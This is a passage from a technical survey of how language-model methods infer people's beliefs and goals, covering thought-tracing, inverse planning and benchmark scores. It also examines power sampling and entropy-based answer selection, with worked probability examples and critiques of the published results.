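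Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, fill some of these gaps with a language model while keeping the structure of the planning model fixed. Many of their stories are about two people who might share food, such as a burrito from a food truck. One language model component lists what the pair might have done instead, and another rates every option for how well it satisfies them, how much effort it takes, and how much it exposes them to each other. The cost of an action is effort plus discomfort, with

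discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ,

where I is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 to 1, and γ sets how closeness reduces the awkwardness.

Suppose biting from the same burrito takes no effort but has a risk of 4, while fetching a knife takes an effort of 2 and has no risk. With γ = 1, the total penalty for biting is 3.6 for coworkers (I = 0.1) and 0.4 for a couple (I = 0.9). Under the corridor rule with β = 1, the coworkers would bite 17% of the time and the couple 83%. If both relationships were equally likely beforehand, two people seen biting from one burrito have an 83% probability of being a couple. If the only knife were at a distant truck and fetching it took an effort of 5, even coworkers would bite 80% of the time, and that probability would drop to 55%.

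Participants made the same kind of adjustment. Over six experiments with 1,554 people, the model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with average changes in belief. Weights fitted to the food stories also predicted judgments about sharing a hairbrush or confiding the details of a breakup, with a correlation of 0.98. Both figures are for averages over many stories, so the model could still be wrong about individual ones. The stories also suit the model, since each offers a risky option, a safer one that takes more effort, and the option of doing without. For a story about envy or tact, a researcher would have to devise a different cost term. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) avoid this need in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* by leaving out the explicit model.

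### People who are not planning

All of these methods assume that people more or less plan, but people often act from habit, follow custom, or forget what they came for. The food-truck study does little to answer this objection. Baker and colleagues made 78 scenarios for their first experiment and left out the five that didn't fit rational agency, so their correlations don't show how people interpret behavior that makes no sense as a plan.

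Lowering β is the simplest way to allow for mistakes, but it treats them as independent, and a man who drives to his old office every Monday is repeating the same mistake. Modeling the agent's planning as limited works better for errors of foresight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2020 that machines need to understand how people fail, and not take failure to reach a goal as evidence that a person never had it. But each kind of failure that a model allows makes actions weaker evidence of goals. If someone sets an alarm for six and gets up at nine, they may have had only a weak wish to get up at six, or a strong one that they failed to act on. An observer who allows for both can't tell which from one morning.

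Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, take the objection further and stop modeling goals and beliefs. They argue that much everyday behavior follows scripts such as "wait for the green light, then go". Their system, ROTE, has a language model write short Python programs that could have produced the actions seen so far, and weights the programs with SMC. ROTE multiplies a program's weight by 1 − ε for each action the program predicts correctly, and by ε divided by the number of other actions for each one it misses. With ε = 0.1 and five possible actions, the factors are 0.9 and 0.025, so a single miss lowers a program's weight by a factor of 36 relative to a program that predicted the action correctly.

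In a grid world and a household simulator, ROTE predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than its competitors, which included AutoToM. The grid-world agents were ten handwritten programs, which favors a method that looks for programs. The test on human players is more persuasive, and there ROTE predicted moves about as well as other people did. Action predictions are also easy to verify, because the observer can wait and see what the agent does. But a program that waits for the green light and then crosses can predict a pedestrian's actions without any hypothesis about where the pedestrian is going.

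## Thought-tracing, where a language model weighs guesses about minds

Unlike ROTE, thought-tracing, which Kim and colleagues proposed in February 2025, uses hypotheses about people's minds, but it has no planner. A language model writes guesses about a character's thoughts in ordinary sentences, rewrites them as the story goes on, and estimates how likely the character's next action is under each guess. Nobody has to define the possible goals or how much each action counts against a plan, so the method can run on any story or conversation. But the weights now depend on the language model's estimates of how people behave.

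### One story from start to finish

Suppose the story has five sentences. Nina puts a cake in the office fridge. She goes to a meeting. Omar moves the cake to the cupboard. Nina comes back and opens the fridge. She walks over to Omar's desk.

To trace Nina's thoughts, the algorithm first turns the story into a sequence of states, actions and perceptions. The language model labels each sentence as Nina's action or a description of the situation, which includes anything Omar does. It then writes down what Nina perceived at each point. She didn't see Omar move the cake, and later she saw that it wasn't in the fridge.

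Next, the model lists four hypotheses about what Nina is thinking in the first sentence and gives each a weight of 1/4. It propagates them by rewriting each one after every new sentence. After Omar moves the cake, one of them might read "Nina still believes the cake is in the fridge." The weights don't change after that sentence, because Nina does nothing in it.

When Nina does act, the model rates how likely her action would be if each hypothesis were true. It chooses from six options, ranging from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The algorithm converts the answers to numbers and rescales them to add up to 1. For the last sentence, the result might look like this:

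| Hypothesis | Likelihood of walking to Omar's desk | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nina thinks Omar moved the cake | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Nina thinks Omar may have seen who took it | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Nina has stopped thinking about the cake and has a question about work | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Nina thinks the cake is still in the fridge | 0.1 | 0.05 |

These weights have an effective sample size of 2.9. The algorithm resamples only when this size falls below 2, so it would keep all four hypotheses. If the first had a likelihood of 0.9 and the others 0.1 each, the effective sample size would be 1.7, and resampling would produce about three copies of the first. Kim and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so exact copies would stay identical. To prevent this, the model paraphrases the hypotheses when they share too many words.

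Finally, the model summarizes the weighted hypotheses at each step and inserts the summaries into the story. The last summary might be "Nina probably suspects that Omar moved the cake, or hopes he knows who did." A language model then reads the annotated story and answers a question about it, such as where Nina will look next. The tracing uses neither the question nor the answer key.

### What the weights leave out

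Kim and colleagues call their method "SMC-like" and say that it doesn't compute full importance weights, because most commercial interfaces don't provide the necessary probabilities. Suppose the model rewrites hypothesis h as h′ after seeing action a. In SMC, the weight would become

w × P(h′ | h) × P(a | h′) / q(h′ | h, a),

where w is the previous weight and q is the proposal. Thought-tracing replaces all of this with P(a | h′), which leaves out both the previous weight and the correction for the proposal.

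The correction matters because the model has already seen the action when it rewrites the hypothesis. Suppose two explanations are equally likely beforehand and give Nina's walk to Omar's desk probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the first should end up with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the model takes proper account of the action as it writes, it already produces the first explanation 75% of the time. Weighting by the likelihood then uses the action a second time. The two explanations get 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, so the first ends up with a share of 0.90, which would be correct if Nina had walked to Omar's desk twice.

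If the proposal were exactly right, the correct factor would be P(a | h), the probability of the action under the old hypothesis. The new hypothesis would get no extra weight for fitting an action that the model already knew about when it wrote that hypothesis.

Nobody has measured how much double counting occurs. The opposite error is also possible. After reading that Nina walked to Omar's desk, the model could add a reason for the walk to every hypothesis. All four hypotheses would then make the action "very likely", so their weights would be equal.

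Leaving out the previous weight loses earlier evidence. Suppose Nina's next action is equally likely under both explanations. The first should keep its probability of 0.75, but under the published formula it falls back to 0.5. This would be harmless if the algorithm had resampled before that action, since resampling turns unequal weights into unequal numbers of copies. But with four hypotheses and a threshold of 2, resampling requires one hypothesis to dominate. If two have likelihoods of 0.9 and two have 0.1, the effective sample size is 2.4, so the algorithm doesn't resample, and the next update erases the difference. The wording of the hypotheses may still reflect some of the earlier evidence, because the model rereads the story so far at every step.

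The starting weights don't reflect how common each thought is. The four hypotheses come from a single list, and each starts with a weight of 1/4, whether it is ordinary or far-fetched. The word-guessing sampler of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues corrected for this.

Paraphrasing is also weaker than the moves SMC normally uses to restore diversity. Those moves can replace a particle with a different hypothesis, but a paraphrase changes only the wording, so any new idea has to come from the propagation step. The trigger for paraphrasing is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both, with a threshold of 0.25. This is a poor measure of similarity in meaning. "Nina thinks Omar moved the cake" and "Nina thinks Omar ate the cake" share five of seven distinct words, a similarity of 0.71, although they describe different actions.

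With all these changes, thought-tracing has no stated target distribution that its results would approach as hypotheses are added. Greedy decoding doesn't draw random samples from a prior, and the weights don't correct for how the hypotheses were proposed. This makes it hard to tell whether a bad result comes from poor sampling or a poor model of people.

### Likelihoods in words

Kim and colleagues could have computed likelihoods from token probabilities for some models, but they found that the six verbal options gave better and more stable results. One reason may be that the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its wording. If Nina says "Any idea where my cake went?", those exact words are very improbable under every hypothesis, and the ratio between two such small probabilities may depend as much on her phrasing as on her thoughts. The verbal options instead describe how likely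 she is to do that kind of thing.

Six options give only a rough scale, so an action that is 85% likely under one hypothesis and 95% likely under another will probably get the same answer for both. The percentages are also only the model's own estimates. Checking them would require studying people whose thoughts are known and counting how often they did what the model rated 90% likely.

Timing is another complication, because when the model rates an action, it also has information about what the character perceived during that action. Nina learns that the cake is gone as she opens the fridge, but she opened it because of what she believed a moment earlier. In a sample trace that Kim and colleagues print, the hypotheses address this by including both what a man expected to find in a cabinet and what he found.

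Some language models are also much worse at predicting actions from mental states than at recognizing the mental states. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three small open models. On SimpleToM, a set of short stories with two-option questions, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters recognized what a character knew 99.4% of the time but predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised this to 63.2%. That figure is more relevant to thought-tracing, where the hypothesis is in the prompt when the model judges the action, but a model with that accuracy on two-option questions is still an unreliable source of likelihoods. Larger models may well do better.

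### Results on four benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested whether the traced thoughts help language models answer questions about stories. They used four benchmarks:

- **ParaphrasedToMi** has stories in which people move objects while others are in or out of the room. The researchers used 600 questions and reported separate scores for true and false beliefs.
- **BigToM** has everyday stories about a person's desires, beliefs and actions. The researchers used 249 questions.
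- **FANToM** has conversations that people join and leave, so each person has heard only part of what was said. The main score counts a conversation as correct only if the model gets every question about it right. The test used 64 conversations with 1,086 questions.
- **MMToM-QA** describes someone searching for an object at home. The questions concern the person's beliefs and goals, and each has two options. The researchers used 200 questions and replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters, because some objects were in odd places, such as a remote control in a fridge.

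The table gives the percentage correct for GPT-4o, with and without chain of thought (prompting the model to reason step by step before it answers). The last row is for DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length.

| Method | ParaphrasedToMi | BigToM | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 98.0 | 11.1 | 56.5 |
| With chain of thought | 67.0 | 98.0 | 40.7 | 56.0 |
| With thought-tracing | 76.0 | 98.8 | 41.5 | 60.0 |
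| With both | 74.3 | 99.2 | 54.7 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 68.3 | 96.8 | 37.9 | 49.0 |

Thought-tracing helped most clearly on ParaphrasedToMi, where it added 16.5 points and beat chain of thought by 9. On FANToM, thought-tracing alone did no better than chain of thought, since the 0.8-point difference amounts to less than one conversation. Combining the two added another 13 points. BigToM left almost no room for improvement.

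The MMToM-QA result is harder to interpret because the chain-of-thought row contains an error. Its average of 56.0 is lower than both of the scores it averages, 82.3 for belief questions and 56.1 for goal questions. If the two scores are right, the average should be about 69, and thought-tracing would not improve on chain of thought.

Kim and colleagues tested thought-tracing with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 on four benchmarks. It raised the score in 14 of the 16 comparisons, although they write that it "consistently improves performance on all tested models across all benchmarks." Gemini's BigToM score stayed at 98.0%, and Llama's MMToM-QA score fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. With only 200 questions, a drop of that size could be chance, but so could GPT-4o's gain from 56.5% to 60.0%. Some gains were also tiny, such as Qwen's rise from 0 to 1.9% on FANToM. Adding chain of thought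 to the traces then raised Qwen's score to 32.1%, but it lowered Gemini's score on ParaphrasedToMi from 74.3% to 61.5%.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 stayed ahead on MMToM-QA, with 70.4% to 76.5% depending on the version and how long it reasoned. On ParaphrasedToMi its best score was 73.0%, below GPT-4o with thought-tracing. The o1 versions answered 96% to 100% of the questions about false beliefs correctly, but only 36% to 49% of those about true beliefs, which should be easier. They may have learned that characters in such stories are usually wrong. With thought-tracing, GPT-4o scored 84.5% on false beliefs and 67.5% on true ones. That is more balanced than o1, but GPT-4o on its own had scored 80.5% on true beliefs.

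Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. More reasoning effort improved o1's score on ParaphrasedToMi but made little difference on MMToM-QA. On ParaphrasedToMi, all the reasoning models wrote more for wrong answers than for right ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to social reasoning. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the conclusion may not hold for later ones.

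### Perception matters more than the weights

To find out which parts of the method help, Kim and colleagues removed two of them, one at a time. In one version, the model no longer wrote down what the character perceived. In the other, all hypotheses kept equal weights. The effective sample size then stays at four, which prevents resampling, so almost nothing of SMC remains. The table gives the change in points on ParaphrasedToMi, FANToM and MMToM-QA, in that order.

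| Model | Without perceptions | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −16.2, −17.0, −7.0 | −4.2, 0.0, −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −12.8, −9.4, 0.0 | −1.8, −2.5, −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −19.5, −20.8, −2.0 | −4.3, −5.7, −9.0 |

Removing perceptions lowers the score by 11.6 points on average, and using equal weights lowers it by 3.7. Most of the drops in the last column are small enough that each could be due to chance. But eight of the nine changes are negative and none is positive, so the weights probably help a little.

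For GPT-4o on ParaphrasedToMi, thought-tracing scores only 59.8% when perceptions are removed, compared with 59.5% without thought-tracing at all. With equal weights, it still scores 71.8%. This makes sense because whether someone knows that an object has moved depends on whether they saw it move, and their actions add little. Similarly, the questions in FANToM depend mainly on who was present for which part of the conversation.

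MMToM-QA is the only one of the three benchmarks where people's actions are the main evidence, and the weights matter more there relative to the gain from thought-tracing. GPT-4o gained 3.5 points from thought-tracing and lost 4 with equal weights, while Gemini gained 4 and lost 9. With only 200 questions, these figures are rough, but they suggest that the other two benchmarks test the weights poorly.

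The ablations don't include a version with a single hypothesis, so they can't show whether keeping several helps. Kim and colleagues also tested a version in which the model could correct its earlier hypotheses during propagation. It did worse in eight of nine comparisons, perhaps because the model's corrections introduced errors that built up.

### Objects that a searcher leaves behind

Kim and colleagues read through the errors on MMToM-QA and found that all the models made the same mistake. When a person searching a home keeps coming across an object without taking it, the model concludes that the person is looking for that object. The natural conclusion is that the person is looking for something else. If someone who wanted a wine glass would leave one in the cabinet only 5% of the time, and someone looking for a book would leave it 95% of the time, leaving the glass there favors the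 book by 19 to 1.

An explicit planner gets this right because it assigns a probability to every available move, including taking the glass. Thought-tracing weighs only the actions in the text, and a story rarely includes a sentence such as "She did not take the glass." The hypothesis that she hoped to find a wine glass also explains why she opened the cabinet, so it can get a high likelihood.

Scores on the goal questions fit this explanation. With thought-tracing alone they fell for all four models:

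| Model | Goal questions, model alone | With thought-tracing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 42.9 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32.7 | 29.6 |

Random guessing would score 50%, while always picking the option Gemini rejected would have scored 78.6%. Gemini's answers therefore contain information about the goal, even though they are usually wrong. Adding hypotheses would not fix this if their likelihoods were all mistaken in the same way.

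Kim and colleagues suspected that the written perceptions might cause the error by drawing attention to whatever the person sees. Removing them didn't raise any model's overall MMToM-QA score, though the ablation has no separate results for goals.

The error also appears in a system that tracks the scene almost perfectly. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, had GPT-4o translate each story into a formal planning language. A program then worked out where each object was and what each character had seen or heard, and GPT-4o answered the question from this record. In one failure, Karen opens a microwave, sees a bag of chips and leaves it there. The record was correct, but GPT-4o still concluded that she was looking for chips.

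Most of the time the formal record was enough. It raised GPT-4o's MMToM-QA score from 61.4% with chain of thought to 88.3%, above the human score of 82.5%. The system keeps no competing hypotheses and uses no weights. Yi and colleagues argue that current theory-of-mind benchmarks mostly test whether a model can track events, which agrees with the ablations of thought-tracing. Of the 40 remaining errors they read on two benchmarks, 27 were mistakes in reasoning from a correct record.

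### Newer models on old and new tests

In *MindZero* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran the original thought-tracing code with newer models on all 600 MMToM-QA questions and did not replace names with letters.

| Model | Alone | With thought-tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 41.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 42.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 54.5 | 59.8 |
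| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2 | 72.3 |

Every model improved with thought-tracing, which is better evidence for the method than the results on the original 200 questions. But GPT-5.2 scored 73.5% when it reasoned at length without thought-tracing. AutoToM, which has the language model build an explicit model of the agent, reached 76.5% with GPT-5.2 and 80.2% with Gemini 3 Flash.

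Thought-tracing was also tested in a grid world, where an agent picks up one colored object and carries it to another. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 64.0% with thought-tracing. The four other models improved, but only to between 50% and 57%, and guessing gives 50%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models saw images when working alone and text descriptions with thought-tracing.

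Kim and colleagues had stressed that thought-tracing needs far fewer output tokens than reasoning models. But total computation also includes processing the tokens a model reads. On MMToM-QA, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 used about seven times as much total computation with thought-tracing as with long reasoning, because thought-tracing needs many separate calls. The 235-billion-parameter version used about a fifth less with thought-tracing. Both models were more accurate with thought-tracing than with long reasoning.

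Newer models need less help on the other benchmarks. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mind the Perspective* that GPT-5.4 with chain of thought correctly answered 99.0% of a set of BigToM questions and 88.0% of the FANToM belief questions. The FANToM figure is an average over single questions, so it can't be compared with GPT-4o's 54.7%, which required every answer about a conversation to be right.

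Nested beliefs are harder. Hi-ToM has questions such as "Where does Elizabeth think Isabella thinks Jacob will look?", with up to four levels of nesting. GPT-5.4 with chain of thought scored 77.8% on a sample of these. Lei and colleagues raised this to 100% by having the model work out what the first person saw, then what the second saw from the first person's point of view, and so on. Their method also tracks what people perceive and uses no weighted hypotheses. It still makes errors on FANToM, such as treating someone who joined at the end of a conversation as if they had heard all of it.

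A model could pass such tests because it is familiar with this type of story. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) instead used tasks in which a model has to act on what others know. Models released before mid-2025 failed all of them, while more recent ones matched people at modeling what others know. Even the strongest models failed to model their own knowledge unless they could write out their reasoning first.

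### Other ways to weight written hypotheses

Some related methods avoid the double counting by making predictions before they use the action. In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write hypotheses about other players' strategies in a game, and strengthen the ones that correctly predict what those players do. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) comes closer to Bayes' rule. Applied to Nina, its algorithm would list what she might do next, such as going to Omar's desk or looking in the cupboard, and have the model give each action a probability under each hypothesis before using what she actually did. The resulting posterior becomes the prior for the next step, so earlier evidence keeps its effect. In the 0.9 and 0.3 example, this gives a posterior of 0.75, and a later action that fits both hypotheses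 equally well doesn't change it. However, the algorithm writes its hypotheses only once, at the start, and has no step for adding one it missed.

Other systems go back to using an explicit model or known correct answers. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) has a language model build a planning model of the scene, then weighs every combination of goal and belief in it. In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) train a network to score each belief update, much like a process reward model. Their training labels come from a simulator that can compute the correct beliefs.

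MindZero, the method that Zhang, Lu and colleagues propose, moves the weighing into training. A language model reads what someone has done so far and writes N hypotheses m₁, …, m_N with probabilities q₁, …, q_N. Its reward is

Σ qᵢ × log[P(actions | mᵢ) × P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ.

For a given list of hypotheses, this reward is highest when each qᵢ is proportional to P(actions | mᵢ) × P(mᵢ), which is Bayes' rule. In the example with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.3, probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 give a reward of −0.51, while the 0.90 and 0.10 that result from counting the likelihoods twice give −0.58. Training therefore discourages the overconfidence that thought-tracing risks, and it needs no labels for what anyone was thinking.

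The prior P(mᵢ) keeps the reward from favoring hypotheses that fit almost any action. For example, the hypothesis that someone wants every object in the kitchen makes whatever they pick up likely, so it would earn a high reward without the prior. In the household experiments, a large language model supplied both the prior and the likelihoods, so the reward still depends on a model's judgment of people. In the grid world, a planner supplied the likelihoods.

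After training on the actions in MMToM-QA's training episodes, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 77.8%, up from 34.8%. It used about a fiftieth of the computation that thought-tracing used with the same model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues then had 12 people do four household tasks in a simulator while a helper guessed their goals and fetched things. With the trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 making the guesses, people finished 19.7% faster than on their own, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training. The standard errors are 6 to 9 points. In a similar test with simulated people, limiting the model to one hypothesis cut the speedup from 19.1% to 10.3%. The thought-tracing paper doesn't include this comparison. The result suggests that keeping several hypotheses is worthwhile when a helper has to decide early.

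### Every benchmark has an answer key

Thought-tracing infers what people think without an answer key, but all the evidence that it works comes from benchmarks that have one. In ParaphrasedToMi, the key follows from the story. For example, if Nina was out of the room when someone moved the cake, she thinks it is still where she left it. Hardly anyone would dispute that answer, and a program could work it out.

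Kim and colleagues had found errors and incoherent stories in the original BigToM benchmark, so they recruited 510 people to answer 600 of its questions again, with about 13 answers for each. They kept the 249 questions on which more than 90% of the answers agreed. Many of the discarded questions had incoherent stories and were sensibly dropped, but others had answer options that were open to debate. This filtering makes the scores more reliable, but it also removes the questions on which people disagree.

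Tests with subtler questions still need reference answers. *DialToM* (2026) grades a model's account of what a speaker in a dialogue thinks or wants against a human reader's account. The model gets up to three points each for making the same claim, citing the same cause and being equally specific. If the reader misunderstood the speaker, a model that understood correctly loses points. ToMATO, a benchmark described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), has language models play the speakers and write down each thought before they talk. This provides known thoughts to compare answers with, but they are a language model's idea of what people think.

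Scoring can also reward a model for overstating its certainty. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well models infer concealed feelings and intentions. A model proposes several thoughts with probabilities, and its score is the sum of each probability times how closely that thought matches a reference answer. Suppose a match counts as 1 and anything else as 0, and a remark was an insult with probability 0.6 and a joke with probability 0.4. A model that reports those probabilities has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that puts everything on "insult" has an expected score of 0.6. The best strategy is to put all the probability on one thought, so a high score doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate.

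The 351 questions that Kim and colleagues dropped from BigToM could provide a first test on disputed cases, once someone removed the incoherent stories. If eight of 13 people think a character knows about a problem and five think not, a good set of weights might split about the same way. The test would measure how well the weights reflect the range of human readings, but not which group understood the character.

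## Weights from the model's own confidence and from rubrics

Thought-tracing gets its weights by asking a language model how likely an action is. Several recent methods instead compute weights from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens it writes, which are available whether or not the text has a verifiable answer. These methods need no answer key or trained scorer, but they assume that models tend to be more confident when they are right.

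### Raising probabilities to a power

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed the target

g(x) = p(x)^α / Z, with α greater than 1.

This is the usual target with the potential Φ(x) = p(x)^(α−1), so the base model provides both the prior and the score. If the base model makes one text three times as probable as another, the target makes it nine times as probable for α = 2 and 81 times for α = 4. Karan and Du chose this target because of evidence that reinforcement learning improves reasoning largely by concentrating probability on solutions the base model could already write, and they wanted to get the same effect by sampling.

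Low-temperature sampling, a common setting in language model software, raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales before drawing the token. Rescaling at every step changes the distribution, as it does with masking, so the result differs from the power target. Suppose opening A has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation, while opening B has a probability of 0.6, spread evenly over six continuations. For α = 2, A's single text gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, and B's six texts get a total of 6 × 0.1² = 0.06. The power target therefore gives A a probability of 0.16/0.22 = 0.73. Low-temperature sampling squares 0.4 and 0.6 without accounting for how each opening continues, so it gives A only 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31.

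*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this gap in terms of the Rényi entropy of the continuations,

H_α = log(Σ r^α) / (1 − α),

where the r are the probabilities of the continuations after a given opening. The odds of A over B under the power target are the low-temperature odds multiplied by exp[(α − 1)(H_α(B) − H_α(A))]. Here H₂ is 0 for A and log 6 for B, so the factor is 6, and it turns odds of 0.44 to 1 into 2.67 to 1.

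Whether this is an improvement depends on what the six texts are. If they are six different wrong guesses, shifting probability to A is an improvement. If they are six wordings of one correct answer, the base model gave that answer a probability of 0.6, and the power target lowers it to 0.27. A program can add up the probabilities of different wordings that give the same mathematical answer. But there are many good ways to write a condolence letter and only a few stock phrases, so the power target favors the stock phrases.

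### Sampling the power target

Karan and Du used Metropolis–Hastings moves on a single text. Their algorithm writes 192 tokens and then makes ten attempts to improve the text so far. Each attempt picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)]),

where q is the probability of proposing the rewritten part. This generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

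*Power-SMC* (2026) uses particles instead, which can run in parallel, and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. With low-temperature sampling as the proposal, the incremental weight is

p(y | h)^α / q(y | h) = Σ p(v | h)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v. Like L(h) for masking, it does not depend on which token the sampler draws. In the example it is 1 after A and 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 after B, which corrects A's share from 0.31 to 0.73. The sum is also equal to exp(−(α − 1)H_α), with H_α now the entropy of the next token. A particle therefore keeps its weight where the model is sure what comes next and loses weight where many tokens are plausible.

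Karan and Du compared their sampler with a model they had trained on mathematics problems using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B with α = 4. The first three columns show the percentage of correct answers. The last shows the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests for general help, where GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one of its own.

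| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |

Low temperature alone accounts for more than half of the gain on MATH500 and HumanEval, but power sampling adds another 8 to 10 points. The last column is weak evidence that the method generalizes beyond verifiable tasks, though Karan and Du take it as a sign that it does. The gain over the base model is 1.5 points, and for Phi-3.5-mini, another of their three models, low temperature did slightly better than power sampling (18.2 against 17.7). They also used a different proposal temperature on this benchmark because it scored better there.

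### What the sampler's errors were hiding

Researchers later asked whether the gains come from the power target. In *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) changed two parts of Power-SMC, including its resampling step. Ordinary resampling makes all weights equal, which removes most light particles. Their method uses Chopthin, an existing resampling scheme that only limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, in this case to about 5.8. A particle whose weight w is below a threshold a survives with probability w/a and then has weight a, a medium particle stays as it is, and a heavy one splits into equal pieces. Expected weights don't change, so the target is the same.

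The other change is how the algorithm picks the final answer. Power-SMC draws one particle with probability proportional to its weight. Ahmadi and colleagues merge identical texts, group the remaining texts by answer, and return the answer that the most distinct texts give. The four combinations have the following scores, averaged over three models and five benchmarks.

| | Draw by weight | Majority of distinct texts |
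|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resampling | 55.7 | 57.3 |
| Chopthin | 56.3 | 58.1 |

Chopthin left at least one correct answer among the 32 particles more often in 13 of the 15 settings, but this did little to improve the accuracy of answers drawn by weight. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the weights don't favor correct solutions on these benchmarks. The majority vote, which uses the weights only to break ties, improved accuracy more than Chopthin did. But a vote requires answers that a program can match, so it would not work for a letter or a piece of advice.

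For Qwen3-4B, a newer model, plain sampling often did better than Power-SMC. Plain sampling scored 82.0% on MATH500 and 39.9% on GPQA, while Power-SMC scored 79.0% and 29.8%. The paper's largest improvement, 10.6 points on GPQA, therefore brings this model back to about its plain sampling score.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the samplers don't reach the power target at realistic budgets. With 64 particles and α = 4, Power-SMC's effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each reset, and the finished texts shared only six distinct openings. A much cruder method did almost as well on MATH500. It writes 16 texts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0% and Power-SMC scored 70.6%. With the instruction-tuned version, both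 scored 76.9%. On GPQA, the cruder method scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower than Power-SMC.

Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to match the power target directly, to see whether a closer match would help. The instruction-trained Qwen model improved to 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, its best results. Phi-3.5-mini did worse on MATH500 than with Power-SMC. The plain Qwen model collapsed into very short answers, and Talwar and colleagues report no score for it.

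This collapse follows from the target. Suppose the base model writes a one-line guess 1% of the time and otherwise writes one of a million equally likely worked solutions. At α = 2, the guess gets a weight of 0.01² = 0.0001, and all the worked solutions together get about 0.000001, so the guess makes up 99% of the target. Beam search has the same preference for short texts. Power-SMC avoids the collapse only because it stays far from its target, so a sampler that followed the target more closely would have given worse answers.

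Predictable text can also be repetitive, because once a model has repeated a sentence several times, another repetition is usually very probable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's sampler to AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on the 2022–2024 exams was 10.0%, the same as with ordinary sampling. Across all the AIME problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

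### Picking the answer with the calmest ending

*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, by Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, uses ordinary (Shannon) entropy in place of the power target. The entropy of the next token is

H = −Σ p(v | h) log p(v | h),

which is 0 if the model is certain and log 6, or about 1.8, if six tokens are equally likely. Their simplest method, intrinsic selection, samples up to 128 finished answers and returns the one with the lowest median entropy near its end. The length of this "tail" is

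√(average length) / (average entropy).

For answers that average 6,000 tokens with an entropy of 0.3, the tail is about 260 tokens long. The printed definition starts the tail at token 260, which would include nearly the whole answer, but the published code takes the last 260 tokens, which fits the stated purpose of isolating the conclusion.

With 32 samples from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, intrinsic selection averaged 44.1% over seven benchmarks, compared with 38.8% for a single sample and 46.0% for a majority vote. Voting beat entropy by 5 to 12 points on the AIME, but entropy did better on a harder mathematics contest, on GPQA and on programming. Correct programs rarely match word for word, so few of them would count as the same answer in a vote over raw text.

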